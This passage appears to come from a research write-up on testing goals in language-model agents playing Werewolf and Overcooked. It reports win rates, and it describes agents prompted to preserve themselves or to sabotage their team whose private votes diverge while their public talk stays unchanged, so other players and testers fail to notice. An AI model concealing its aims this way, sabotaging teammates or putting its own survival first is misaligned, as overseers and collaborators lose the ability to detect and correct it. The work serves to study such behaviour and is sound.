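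| Doctor's objective | Qwen 3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the village | 5.7% | 15.3% | 9.1% | 13.6% |
| Stay alive | 38.0% | 70.3% | 23.7% | 33.3% |
| Help the werewolves | 17.1% | 59.7% | 16.2% | 21.0% |

Replacing the written objective changed the Doctor's behavior, and the self-preserving objective had the same kind of effect when the researchers used a different model. The written objective therefore comes close to meeting both conditions for a goal-bearing component, at least for this player. The model still affects behavior, though. Gemma protected itself in 59.7% of cases even when its objective was to help the werewolves, so a tester who saw only that figure could easily conclude that Gemma was trying to survive.

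It is harder to tell whether the village team's goal changed. When no member's objective was changed, the village won about 71% of games. A self-preserving member lowered this by 13.75 points on average, although the drop was statistically significant in only a few combinations of model and role. A saboteur lowered it much more, by up to 57 points when it was the Seer. But the other villagers still tried to exile werewolves and failed more often, so the lower win rate shows that one changed member can make the team much less competent, not that the team has adopted that member's goal.

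The written reasoning of players with different objectives fell into fairly distinct groups, and saboteurs voted very differently in private, but what they said in the discussion barely changed. The other players mostly failed to identify them, even when prompted to consider whether someone might be pursuing a different objective, and a tester who read only the shared channel would also have missed the change. The groups overlapped most for werewolves who wanted to stay alive and werewolves who wanted their team to win, probably because a werewolf usually needs its team to win in order to survive. Many of the same actions serve both objectives, so few situations in the game can distinguish them.

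Teammates can also correct a member whose aim has changed. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) put three types of misaligned agent into four-player teams in a version of the cooking game Overcooked, where players talk and act at the same time. One type's actions didn't match its words, another took over other players' roles, and the third disrupted the team's overall progress. Across 720 episodes, the teams' robustness depended less on detection alone than on whether a single chat message both identified the agent responsible and explained what was wrong. This kind of correction can make the changed member's aim look unimportant, so the tester should repeat the replacement with the chat switched off.
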